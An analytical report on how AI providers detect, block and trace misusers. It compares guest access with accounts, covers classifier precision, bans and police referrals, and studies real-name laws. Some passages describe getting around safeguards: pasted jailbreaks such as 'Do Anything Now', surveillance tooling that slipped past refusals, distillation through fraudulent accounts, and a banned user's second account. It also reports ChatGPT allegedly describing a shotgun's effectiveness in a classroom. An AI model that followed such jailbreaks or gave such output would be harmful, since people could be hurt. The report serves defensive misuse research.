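Accounts don't help a provider detect misusers who need only one conversation. If 100 different people each ask one dangerous question, a rule that acts after a user's third flag catches none of them, whether or not they have logged in. The provider must rely on the model's refusal, the classifier and the review of each conversation.

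### Honest users who set off the classifier every day

The 99% figure assumes that false flags fall on honest users at random, which is almost certainly false. Some honest users write about suspicious subjects all the time. Novelists write about poisonings, and security staff attack their own company's systems to test them.

Suppose that for one honest user in 1,000, or about 1,000 people in all, the classifier flags half of their conversations. Each of them has a 94.5% chance (968 in 1,024) of getting at least three flags in ten conversations, so the three-flag rule picks out about 945 of them along with the ten misusers. Precision falls from 99% to about 1%, roughly what it was when the provider counted single conversations.

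A provider could easily overlook this problem when it tests its classifier, because the novelists and security staff raise the share of honest conversations it wrongly flags only from 0.1% to 0.15%. The provider has to group the flags by user to discover that a third of the false flags come from a thousandth of the users.

Raising the threshold to eight flags out of ten helps somewhat. The provider then picks out about 55 honest users and nine of the ten misusers, for a precision of about 15%. A longer history helps more. With 20 conversations over two days, a threshold of 16 flags picks out about six honest users and still catches nine or ten misusers, which raises precision to 62%. The longer the provider can follow each user, the more clearly it can distinguish people who set off the classifier half the time from people who set it off nine times out of ten. Misusers can blur this difference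 by also having many harmless conversations.

An account history can also protect honest users. Reviewers could read a novelist's conversations once, decide that they are harmless and record this in the account. If the same people come as guests with new identifiers every day, reviewers have to review about 945 of them again each day, or more than 28,000 a month. The novelists may also get the same unnecessary refusals every day. A provider would still have to recheck cleared accounts occasionally, in case someone has stolen one.

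### What WildChat's 10% means

WildChat offers some direct evidence of what people do without a login. Its two chatbots ran from April 2023 to May 2024, and people used them from 204,736 network addresses. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, a high share that Zhao and colleagues called surprising. According to OpenAI's Moderation tool, 88.51% of the toxic messages were sexual.

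The study can't establish that anonymity causes this behavior, because it had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots after logging in. Free access to GPT-4 may have raised the figure by attracting people whom other services had refused, and many users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules) that they had found online. But everyone had to agree twice that the researchers could record and publish their conversations, which may have lowered the figure by putting off people with something to hide, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

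The figure also counts messages, and a few people can send many of them. The most common jailbreak, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 each. The share of users who wrote toxic messages could therefore be quite different from 10%.

Toxicity also differs from misuse. An adult who writes an erotic story may break a provider's rules without harming anyone, and a polite phishing email is harmful but not toxic. The one-in-100,000 base rate in the calculation above refers to serious misuse, so WildChat's figure isn't evidence for or against it.

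*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had published through the sharing links of five assistants. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages, less than half the 6.05% it flagged in WildChat. People presumably don't share their most embarrassing chats, so this figure is probably too low for ordinary use. Across the five assistants, the rate ranged from 1.3% for the search assistant Perplexity to 4.0% for Grok. Who uses a service and how researchers collect the chats can evidently change the rate by a factor of two or three, which is as large as any effect one might attribute to the lack of a login.

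A provider could measure how anonymity affects misuse by requiring a login from a random half of its visitors and counting the same kinds of misuse in both halves. It would also have to track the people who left at the login page, because otherwise it might mistake their departure for better behaviour.

### Cases that investigators pieced together

Anthropic's report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to fake news. Claude has no guest access, so everyone involved used an account or an access key, either their own or someone else's. The cases show that an account requirement doesn't keep out determined misusers. They also show how much investigators can learn by linking conversations or accounts.

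One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali. His software repeatedly asked Claude for a batch of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. A provider that saw only one batch might have taken it for satire or a writing exercise. By linking the accounts, Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and a note in which he wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

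In another investigation, Anthropic connected 16 accounts to two Iranian security units. Claude had refused their explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Browser extensions and database screens are ordinary requests for a coding assistant. The purpose became clear from the accounts as a group, since both units were building tools for the same central system, which held files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts.

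How Anthropic first noticed most of these operations is unclear, because it mentions only "internal investigations" or "internal detections". Three of the cases with a clear starting point did not begin with a user's history. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform led to an account that was mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. The biology classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

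A classifier could have blocked the chikungunya request just as well if it had come from a guest. The provider would then have started with the text, a network address and a cookie. It might still have found the platform, because some of the links Anthropic uses don't depend on accounts. In a Chinese surveillance case, for instance, Anthropic found a second group of accounts through shared infrastructure, which can mean network addresses or servers.

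Linking can also lead investigators to harmless activity. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An account can also mix requests from different people. One account used to get help with a grant application for research on pox viruses turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A French-speaking hacker worked for a month entirely with stolen access keys, which mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners.

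Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, and it found them with methods that rely heavily on accounts. Misusers whom Anthropic failed to link don't appear in the report, so it can't show what share of misuse linking catches or how much a provider with guests would miss. There were certainly more cases than the published ones. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse alone.

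### The same text from many users

A provider can sometimes detect an operation by comparing many users, even if it can't follow any one of them for long. If thousands of new guests send the same unusual instructions on the same afternoon, a single program is probably sending them.

In the largest campaign in Anthropic's report, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, a practice known as distillation. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account, which a busy programmer's software might also produce. But the operators added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A provider could search for such a prompt in guest conversations too, because the search requires only the text.

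Operators can make misuse harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated requests, which the provider must separate out before it can see the pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of other customers.

Identical text can also come from unrelated people. In WildChat, 531 users sent the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, and many presumably copied it from social media. Repeated text is therefore better evidence of a shared source than of a single sender, and identifying authors by their writing style is even less reliable. Timing, network addresses and device details can help a provider distinguish many people sending a popular prompt from a script sending it repeatedly.

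### Identifiers that business customers pass on

Many people use a frontier model through another company's app. As with Duck.ai, the model's provider knows which company is sending the requests but usually can't tell that company's users apart. Some providers therefore ask their business customers to attach a user identifier to each request.

OpenAI calls this a safety identifier, and its *Safety best practices* recommends but doesn't require it for products in which individual people interact with a model. It replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. Companies that pass requests on to several providers may offer the same field. Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, for example, explains how developers using its gateway can send an identifier of up to 64 characters.

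The identifier should be a pseudonym, so that the provider can link a user's requests without learning the user's name. OpenAI advises businesses to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a code that is always the same for the same input. But anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match, unless the business mixes in a secret before hashing. Vercel suggests a random number for each user as an alternative, which avoids this problem.

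OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when a business sends user identifiers, OpenAI can block an individual who misuses the model instead of the whole organisation. A milder option is to delay replies to a suspicious user while OpenAI runs additional checks, and send nothing if the checks fail. Businesses therefore have a selfish reason to send identifiers, since without them a business could lose access to the model because of one abusive user.

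OpenAI and Vercel both say that businesses should send a session ID, a code that stands for one visit, for visitors who haven't logged in. The provider can then count flags during that visit, but a visitor who comes back the next day will probably have a new ID, so no long history builds up. The limits of guest access therefore also apply to business customers' apps. The provider also has to trust the business to assign the IDs properly, because an app that sent the same ID for everyone would make all its users look like one very active user.

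Session IDs could also help detect misuse through a privacy relay such as Duck.ai. If the relay sent one with each request, the model provider could see that many harmful requests came from a single visitor, without learning that visitor's network address. But the provider could also link each honest visitor's requests during a session, which people who choose a privacy relay may not want.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often software leaves these identifiers out. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues provide the nearest evidence in *LLM Code Smells* (2026). They wrote a program to search for poor coding practices in 692 open-source projects that use language models. It found eight places, in five projects, where the code had a user or session identifier available but didn't pass it to the model provider. The researchers confirmed all eight by hand.

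The program found that five of the 692 projects (0.7%) omitted an identifier, but the rest don't necessarily send one. It counted an omission only if the same file also contained clear signs of multiple users, such as a login or session variable. Many projects keep that code in a separate file, and others have only one user and need no identifier. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues couldn't estimate how many omissions their program had missed and advise caution about the low number. Open-source projects may also differ from commercial apps, which probably send most of the traffic. OpenAI could measure the omission rate for its own models by counting how many requests from multi-user apps carry an identifier.

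## Blocking and tracing a misuser

A provider that detects misuse can respond in ways ranging from refusing a request to calling the police. The mildest responses work about as well on guests as on account holders. The stronger ones require the provider to recognise the user again or find out who they are.

### What a provider can do

The model can refuse a request or end the conversation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. This stops a conversation that has been getting worse over many messages, but the user can start another. The provider can treat the next conversation more cautiously if the user has an account, but for a guest it can do so only while the guest keeps the same cookie.

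Throttling, or slowing a user down, also lasts only as long as the identifier. The provider can instead block the identifier, but a guest can escape a cookie block by deleting the cookie. A block on a network address is harder to escape, but it also affects anyone else using that address. In the earlier example, where 100 people use the assistant from one address on a given day, a one-day block aimed at one misuser also stops the other 99, and the misuser may be able to get back in by switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data.

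A user whose account is banned loses their history and any subscription, which is much more than a guest has to lose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and that the company tries to detect and stop new ones.

The provider can also contact someone other than the user. Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's may get an alert if OpenAI's staff see signs of acute distress. Presumably, they get no alert if the teenager uses ChatGPT as a guest. In the most serious cases, OpenAI tells the police. It can report a guest too, though it has less information to give the police.

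Guests are also worse off than account holders when the provider blocks them by mistake. Anthropic lets people appeal against a ban, but they have to log in with the banned account to reach the form. A guest blocked because of someone else on the same network has no account to appeal with, and may have to wait, change networks or sign up.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Some of this sixteenfold increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The 2026 page mentions bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy.

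Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many were for dangerous use. Probably very few were, since it reported only 832 bans for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The total shows that requiring an account doesn't keep rule-breakers out. If all the banned accounts had passed Anthropic's phone check, which allows three accounts per number, their owners would have needed at least 3.8 million numbers. Either phone numbers are easy to get, or Anthropic bans many accounts before they pass the check.

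Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage shows how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, because people who run thousands of fake accounts seldom appeal, and some people banned by mistake will have given up or gone to a competitor. Still, the overturned bans mean that a lot of people lost access for a while because of a mistake.

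### How often governments ask for data

Providers divide government data requests into two main kinds. Non-content requests cover account details such as a name, email address or payment record, and content requests cover what the user typed and what the assistant replied. In an emergency, police can also ask for data without a court order, and the provider decides whether to help.

| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
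|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency*, and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports. Non-content requests to OpenAI rose almost elevenfold in 18 months but are still very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and for seven of its 20 other requests. OpenAI's table leaves out American national security requests, which the law lets it report only as a range (0–249 for that half-year).

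Far more information goes to the authorities through reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI's reports may include information about the user as well as the material, and the center passes reports to the police. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known abuse images. A guest service that doesn't accept uploads, such as signed-out Gemini, would produce few reports of this kind.

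### From a conversation to a person

Suppose a guest asks an assistant for help planning an attack on a particular school, and the provider tells the police. Investigators then have to work through a chain of records to identify the guest.

| Step | Record needed | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation to browser | A cookie value stored with the conversation | The provider and the user's browser | Up to two years in the browser for OpenAI's "oai-did"; no published period for the provider's copy | The user deletes the cookie or used a private window |
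| Browser to network address | The address and exact time of each request | The provider | No published period; up to 90 days after a valid US police request, and another 90 if police ask again | The user went through a VPN or relay |
| Address to subscriber | A log of which customer had the address at that time | The internet company | Depends on the country and company | The log has expired, or many customers shared the address |
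| Subscriber to person | Evidence of who was using the device | The household, and police if they search it | Until someone deletes it | Several people use the device or the Wi-Fi |

The preservation periods come from OpenAI's policy on government requests. OpenAI warns that it may no longer have the records if no one has asked it to preserve them. How long internet providers keep records varies even more. Australian law makes them keep IP address records for two years, but the United States has no general rule, so whether a delay of a few months matters depends on the provider and the country.

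Shared addresses also make tracing harder. When an internet company puts 2,000 customers behind one address, it tells their traffic apart by the port number it assigns to each connection. To identify one customer, investigators usually need the address, the port and a time accurate to the second. If the AI provider stored only the address, the internet company may only be able to offer a list of customers who were online.

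A VPN (virtual private network) sends the user's traffic through another company's servers, so the AI provider sees that company's IP address. Investigators have to ask the VPN company who was connected, and many VPN companies say they keep no record of this. With a residential proxy, the IP address leads to the home of someone who may have had nothing to do with the conversation.

Even when every record survives, an internet bill only shows who pays for the connection. The person who typed the message could be a child, a lodger, a visitor or a neighbour who knows the Wi-Fi password. Police may have to seize devices to find out. If the cookie on a seized laptop matches the one stored with the conversation, that is good evidence that the conversation came from that browser, but it doesn't show who was typing.

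Some users identify themselves by writing their name, school or employer in the chat, which makes tracing unnecessary. Others reveal themselves through what they publish elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and attempts to hide the operators' Russian origins. Investigators could have followed the same trail if users without accounts had generated the posts.

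### What different accounts add to the chain

Even with a false name and a throwaway email address, an account can be more useful to investigators than a cookie, mainly because it links many logins. Cloudflare, which receives government requests for customer data, includes login times and network addresses in its *Transparency Report*'s description of basic subscriber information. Each login gives investigators another chance to find a network address that helps identify the user.

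A misuser who remembers to switch on a VPN 95% of the time has a 5% chance of exposing their real IP address in any one session. Over 60 logins to the same account, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A guest who used a fresh cookie for each of 60 sessions would slip just as often, but the provider might not be able to connect an exposed session to the other 59.

If the account is paid, investigators can also identify the person through the bank that issued the card. They then don't need the internet provider, which may have deleted its logs. This fails if the card is stolen, belongs to someone else or is a prepaid card bought with cash.

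An account verified with a government ID can give investigators a legal name directly. That name belongs to the person who passed the check, but someone else may since have bought, borrowed or stolen the account. Investigators still need to establish who typed the message, a step that is more tempting to skip when the identification looks strong.

### What a US warrant can get

Police in the United States need a subpoena, court order or search warrant to get account details from OpenAI, and a search warrant or its equivalent to get the text of chats (OpenAI, 2026). Police elsewhere may have to request data under a treaty between governments, which takes longer. OpenAI can disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

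A US police request to OpenAI must specify the records and period it covers and "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Detectives can easily identify the account if they have the suspect's email address. OpenAI can then search that account and, if it still has the chats, hand over those from the period in the warrant, whichever device the suspect used.

Police can't name an account when the user was a guest, and the policy doesn't specify what they should supply instead. They could presumably supply a network address and a time, or a cookie value from a seized phone. Either would probably produce fewer conversations than an account would, because each covers only one connection or one browser. If police have only a piece of text and want to know who asked ChatGPT to write it, they can't name an account even if the user had one. OpenAI would have to search other people's conversations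 to find that user.

OpenAI normally notifies users of a government request before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. This gives them a chance to object in court. OpenAI has no reliable way to notify a guest, who may therefore be less able to contest a warrant, though a guest is also less likely to be identified in one.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Canada. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

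At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it decided the account did not meet this threshold. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI also said it tries to avoid excessive referrals because a police visit can be distressing.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI representatives did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack.

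The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP named her publicly, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had missed it. The company shared the account with the police and promised to improve those systems, strengthen its referral rules and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

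According to The Logic, OpenAI also said that it would have reported the June 2025 messages under its new rules. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By April OpenAI was describing its criteria as flexible. The risk still has to be imminent and credible, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to tell the police.

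OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or were false alarms. It has promised a community safety report every six months from early 2027. British Columbia has sued the company for failing to alert the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

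If Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT as a guest, the automated system could still have flagged the text. Reviewers might have seen less of it, because they could have linked only the conversations that shared a cookie, and a weaker pattern would have made a referral even less likely. If OpenAI had called the police anyway, it could have given them a network address. More than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, which was probably enough time to trace the address if the internet provider still had its logs.

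But OpenAI had identifying information from an account, and a human review, when it chose not to refer the case to the police. A login requirement would not have changed that decision, and the second account shows that the ban achieved little. In September 2026 The Canadian Press reported on an article about alleged chats in which ChatGPT vividly explained how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, the model should have refused, whether or not the user was a guest.

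The account did help after the attack. OpenAI found the second account once it had her name, which suggests that something in the account identified her. If she had used guest conversations instead, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to search by until police examined her devices.

### A referral in Brazil

Rijo describes a case from Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer aged 36 after a referral from OpenAI. The farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was freed on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

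His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a sentence that reads like a plan may have been an answer to the chatbot's question or part of a story he was writing with it. OpenAI presents the case as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but an arrest doesn't show that an attack would have happened.

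Guest access might have made this case harder to build, because the accusation covers two months of conversations. A guest who kept the same cookie could have left a similar record, but one who used private windows would have left separate chats, perhaps none alarming enough to report. The FBI would also have had to send Brazil a network address instead of account details, and Brazilian police would have had to trace it while a child might have been in danger.

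### Recognising people by what they write

A guest can delete a cookie and hide a network address, but the provider still sees what they write. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text is enough to recognise someone. It focuses mainly on privacy relays, but the same method could link a guest to any account they have with the provider.

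The researchers used two collections of real conversations. They took 172,509 conversations by 25,357 users from a newer, larger release of WildChat. The other collection, SWE-Chat, contained 3,989 conversations between 146 users and AI coding agents. They sorted each collection by date and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. A program then compared these conversations with older ones from known users.

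To compare conversations, the program turned each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content. Conversations about similar things get similar numbers. In the simplest version, the program found the closest older conversation and named its author, unless its confidence in the match was too low. Some of the anonymous users did not appear in the older data, so the program should not have matched them to anyone. The researchers set the minimum confidence so that the program wrongly matched 10% of these users to someone.

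At that setting, the program recognised 50–75% of the coding users who appeared in the older data, and up to about 10% of the general chat users. Random guessing recognised at most 5% and 1%, respectively. In one example, out of more than 40,000 candidates, the program linked two conversations that the same WildChat user had held five months apart. It generally did worse when its known conversations were older.

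The coding figure rests on only about 30 known users, so each person changes it by about three percentage points. The program may also have recognised projects more than people. A programmer who works on the same software for months keeps asking about the same functions and bugs, and the researchers removed file paths and project names but not the substance of the work. They had no username for some projects, so they counted each of those projects as a user. In WildChat, the researchers treated conversations with the same network address, browser details and language setting as one user's, which can merge people who share a connection.

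These results mean guests have less privacy, because a provider could use even a probable match to choose advertisements or decide whose account to look at more closely. Pham and colleagues don't report that any provider does this. They also tested programs that rewrite prompts to hide names and personal style, but these made little difference. They counted a user as recognised if even one conversation gave them away, so a defence had to work in every conversation.

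Accusing someone requires much better evidence. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant as guests, and 200 of them also have accounts with the same provider. At the WildChat rates, the program correctly matches 20 of the 200 and wrongly matches 80 of the other 800, so four out of five matches point to an account holder who didn't write the conversation. At the coding rates, the program correctly matches 100 to 150 people and still wrongly matches 80, so 35–44% of the matches are wrong. The real results would be somewhat worse, since the program can also match a guest who has an account to someone else's account.

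A real provider would have to search far more accounts than the researchers did, which gives the program more chances to find the wrong person. The WildChat data also left out toxic conversations, so the test provides little evidence about how the program handles the kind of text that would prompt an investigation. The program may mistake two strangers for the same person because both ask about the same unusual poison.

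Pham and colleagues also had programs sort anonymous conversations into groups by author, without trying to name anyone. This could help a provider notice a misuser who keeps returning with a fresh cookie. The best methods scored about 0.4–0.5 on general chat, where 1 is perfect grouping. A score of 0.45 could mean that fewer than half the conversations in a typical group belong to the same author, and that the group is missing more than half of that author's conversations. An investigator could use such a group to decide what to read next, but would need other evidence before blocking anyone or calling the police.

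## What real-name rules did to abuse and participation

In the Tumbler Ridge case, neither an account nor a ban was enough. People who favour stronger identification can reply that an ordinary account is weak evidence of who someone is, and that users would behave differently if they had to prove it. A real-name rule makes users prove their legal identity to the service, display it publicly, or both. Governments and websites have tried several versions, and researchers have compared what people wrote under each. Their evidence comes from comment sections, forums and social networks, where people write for an audience, so it may not apply to private chats with an assistant.

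### The case for deterrence

The best reason to require real names is that they could deter misuse, whereas blocking and tracing start only after it has happened. The provider may seldom have to look anyone up if users believe it can find them. Honest users only have to prove their identity once. The rule should work best on people who act on impulse and haven't thought about VPNs or false accounts, and they probably far outnumber professional criminals.

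In the simplest version of the argument, people weigh what they gain from abuse against

expected penalty = chance that anyone pursues the abuse × chance of tracing it × size of the penalty

Suppose the penalty is as bad as losing $5,000, investigators pursue 2% of abuse cases, and they can trace 30% of the anonymous cases they pursue. The expected penalty is $30. If identification raises the tracing rate to 95%, the expected penalty rises to $95, which should deter a person who values the abuse at $50.

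Arthur Santana of the University of Houston found that 53% of anonymous comments on newspaper articles contained vulgar, racist, profane or hateful language, according to Campus Technology's *U Houston Research* (2014). Anonymous commenters were significantly more likely to be uncivil than commenters on newspapers that didn't allow anonymity, but those newspapers may also have had different readers or stricter moderators.

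The formula also shows that the argument could fail if few cases of abuse are pursued, even when tracing improves. If only 0.2% are pursued, identification raises the expected penalty from $3 to $9.50, and the person in the example still goes ahead.

### Known to the service or shown to other users

Proving a name to the service makes it easier for the service or the police to punish a user. Displaying the name publicly also exposes the user to friends, employers and strangers, who can punish them without any investigation, even for saying something unpopular. The main cases changed these two requirements separately, though many arguments about "real names" treat them as one.

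| Case | What the service learned | What other users saw |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's 2007 law | Legal identity, which many sites already had | Usually a nickname, as before |
| Huffington Post, December 2013 | A linked Facebook account | Usually a nickname, as before |
| Huffington Post, June 2014 | Little that was new | Facebook name and picture |
| German petition site | Not what the study compared | A name, if the commenter chose to show it |
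| Weibo registration, 2012 | Legal identity | A nickname, as before |
| Weibo location labels, 2022 | Nothing new | The user's approximate location |

### South Korea's law

South Korea's real-name rules began with a 2004 amendment to its election law, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. The amendment required people to enter their resident registration number, a national identification number, before posting on election-related websites. Politicians were worried about how unregulated posts might affect election results.

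Support for a wider rule grew around 2005, after anonymous users viciously attacked several people online. In one notorious case, a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her parents.

The wider law took effect in July 2007. It covered web portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009, according to *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 decision on the law.

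People had to verify their identity only to post, and they could still use a nickname. Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to check the person's details, such as a name and registration number. The sites then had to keep the information until six months after the post came down, so they could end up keeping it forever if the post stayed up. The regulator exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it considered them private.

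Online libel was punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000), and police reported a number of prosecutions, so the threat behind the law was credible.

### Did abuse fall in South Korea?

The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that the law had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Poynter doesn't specify whether the number of malicious comments fell by 0.9% or their share of all comments fell by 0.9 percentage points. If 14% of comments had been malicious before the law, a 0.9-point drop would have reduced that share by about 6%. Either would be a small effect for a law that required identity checks on everyone who posted on the country's biggest sites.

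Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect. They collected posts from two forums subject to the law. One was a political forum on a major portal, where people used nicknames. The other, a leading newspaper's forum, had always displayed real names, so the law should have mattered less there. They searched for 34 swear words in posts from the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and from the same periods a year earlier. The table gives the share of posts containing at least one of these words.

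| Forum | Year | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, with nicknames | 2006, no law | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Portal, with nicknames | 2007, law begins | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Newspaper, with real names | 2006, no law | 6.88% | 5.17% |
| Newspaper, with real names | 2007, law begins | 4.66% | 4.71% |

On the portal, the share fell by 28% at a time of year when it had risen the year before. On the newspaper's forum it barely changed. This is decent evidence that the law reduced swearing on the portal, at least for two months. Slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for the president, also became less common there, falling from 31.2% of posts to about 27.7%. (The study prints 22.73% for the second figure, but its results for separate groups of users imply the higher one.)

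The newspaper's figures weaken the case for displaying names. Before the law, its named commenters swore almost as often as the portal's nicknamed ones, and afterwards they swore more often. They used fewer slanderous expressions, but the two forums may have attracted quite different people.

Most large South Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before the law required it, and their existing users didn't have to do anything new, so the portal probably learned little about its regular users in July 2007. Publicity about the law may have reminded them that they were traceable, which would support the deterrence argument, since deterrence depends on what people believe. But if so, the study can't show what happens when a service first starts collecting legal names.

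The long-term evidence is weaker. Over six months, the share of portal posts with swear words fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but the number of posts rose from about 18,000 a month to 44,000. South Korea elected a new president that December, and the campaign may have brought in newcomers who swore less. The regulator's smaller figure could also be right, since Cho and Kim studied only one forum with nicknames.

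### Which users changed

Swearing fell proportionally most among the portal's heaviest users. Among people who posted at least 16 times a month, the share of posts with swear words fell by about half, from 2.11% to 1.03%. This group accounted for more than half of the total drop in such posts. Among people who posted only once a month, the share fell from 19.0% to 16.1%.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals, using a regression that compares each group of users in 2007 with the average user in 2006, not with the same group in 2006. This analysis seems to show the opposite, with light users who had sworn before the law becoming less likely to swear again and the heaviest users becoming more likely to. But someone who posts every day has many more chances to swear again than someone who posts once a month, so the regression could have produced this pattern even if the law had no effect.

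In the study's raw figures, 31.7% of the 199 people who swore on the portal in the month before the law swore again in the month after it. A year earlier, without the law, the figure was 30.2% of 378 people. So people who were already abusive were about as likely to repeat it with the law as without it. The overall drop could have come from fewer abusive posts per person, or from changes in who was posting.

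### Who stopped posting

In the first 60 days of the law, the number of posts on the portal fell by about 10% and the number of people posting by about 4%. Six months later both were far higher than before, probably because of the election. A companion study, *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013), concluded that the law reduced participation only in the short term.

A total can recover even if some people leave for good, because others may replace them. Of the people who posted on the portal in the month before the law, 31.2% posted again in the month after it, compared with 37.4% a year earlier. On the newspaper's forum, the figure rose from 42.6% to 53.9%. The contrast suggests that the law drove some people away from the portal, where users had nicknames, although different news in the two summers could also explain it. The study doesn't show whether the people who left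 were abusive or had merely become nervous.

### A second test, during the 2012 election

By April 2012 the law was nearing its end, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) used this difference between sites to study 13,219 political comments posted on 26 sites during a two-week election campaign. Five sites still verified commenters and 21 did not. On every site, people could also choose to log in through a social network, which displayed a link to their profile beside the comment.

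Swearing or name-calling appeared in 18.1% of comments on the sites that verified identities, compared with 11.5% on the other sites. Heavy commenters were more active on the verified sites, but that explains little of the gap. If light, moderate and heavy commenters had each written the same share of comments on both kinds of site, the verified sites' figure would still have been about 17%.

Showing a profile to other readers, by contrast, was associated with less abuse. Among people who logged in through a social network, 10.7% of comments were abusive, compared with 17.0% among those who didn't. The difference was clearest among people who wrote four to nine comments. Among those who wrote one to three, the rates were nearly the same (13.0% and 13.1%).

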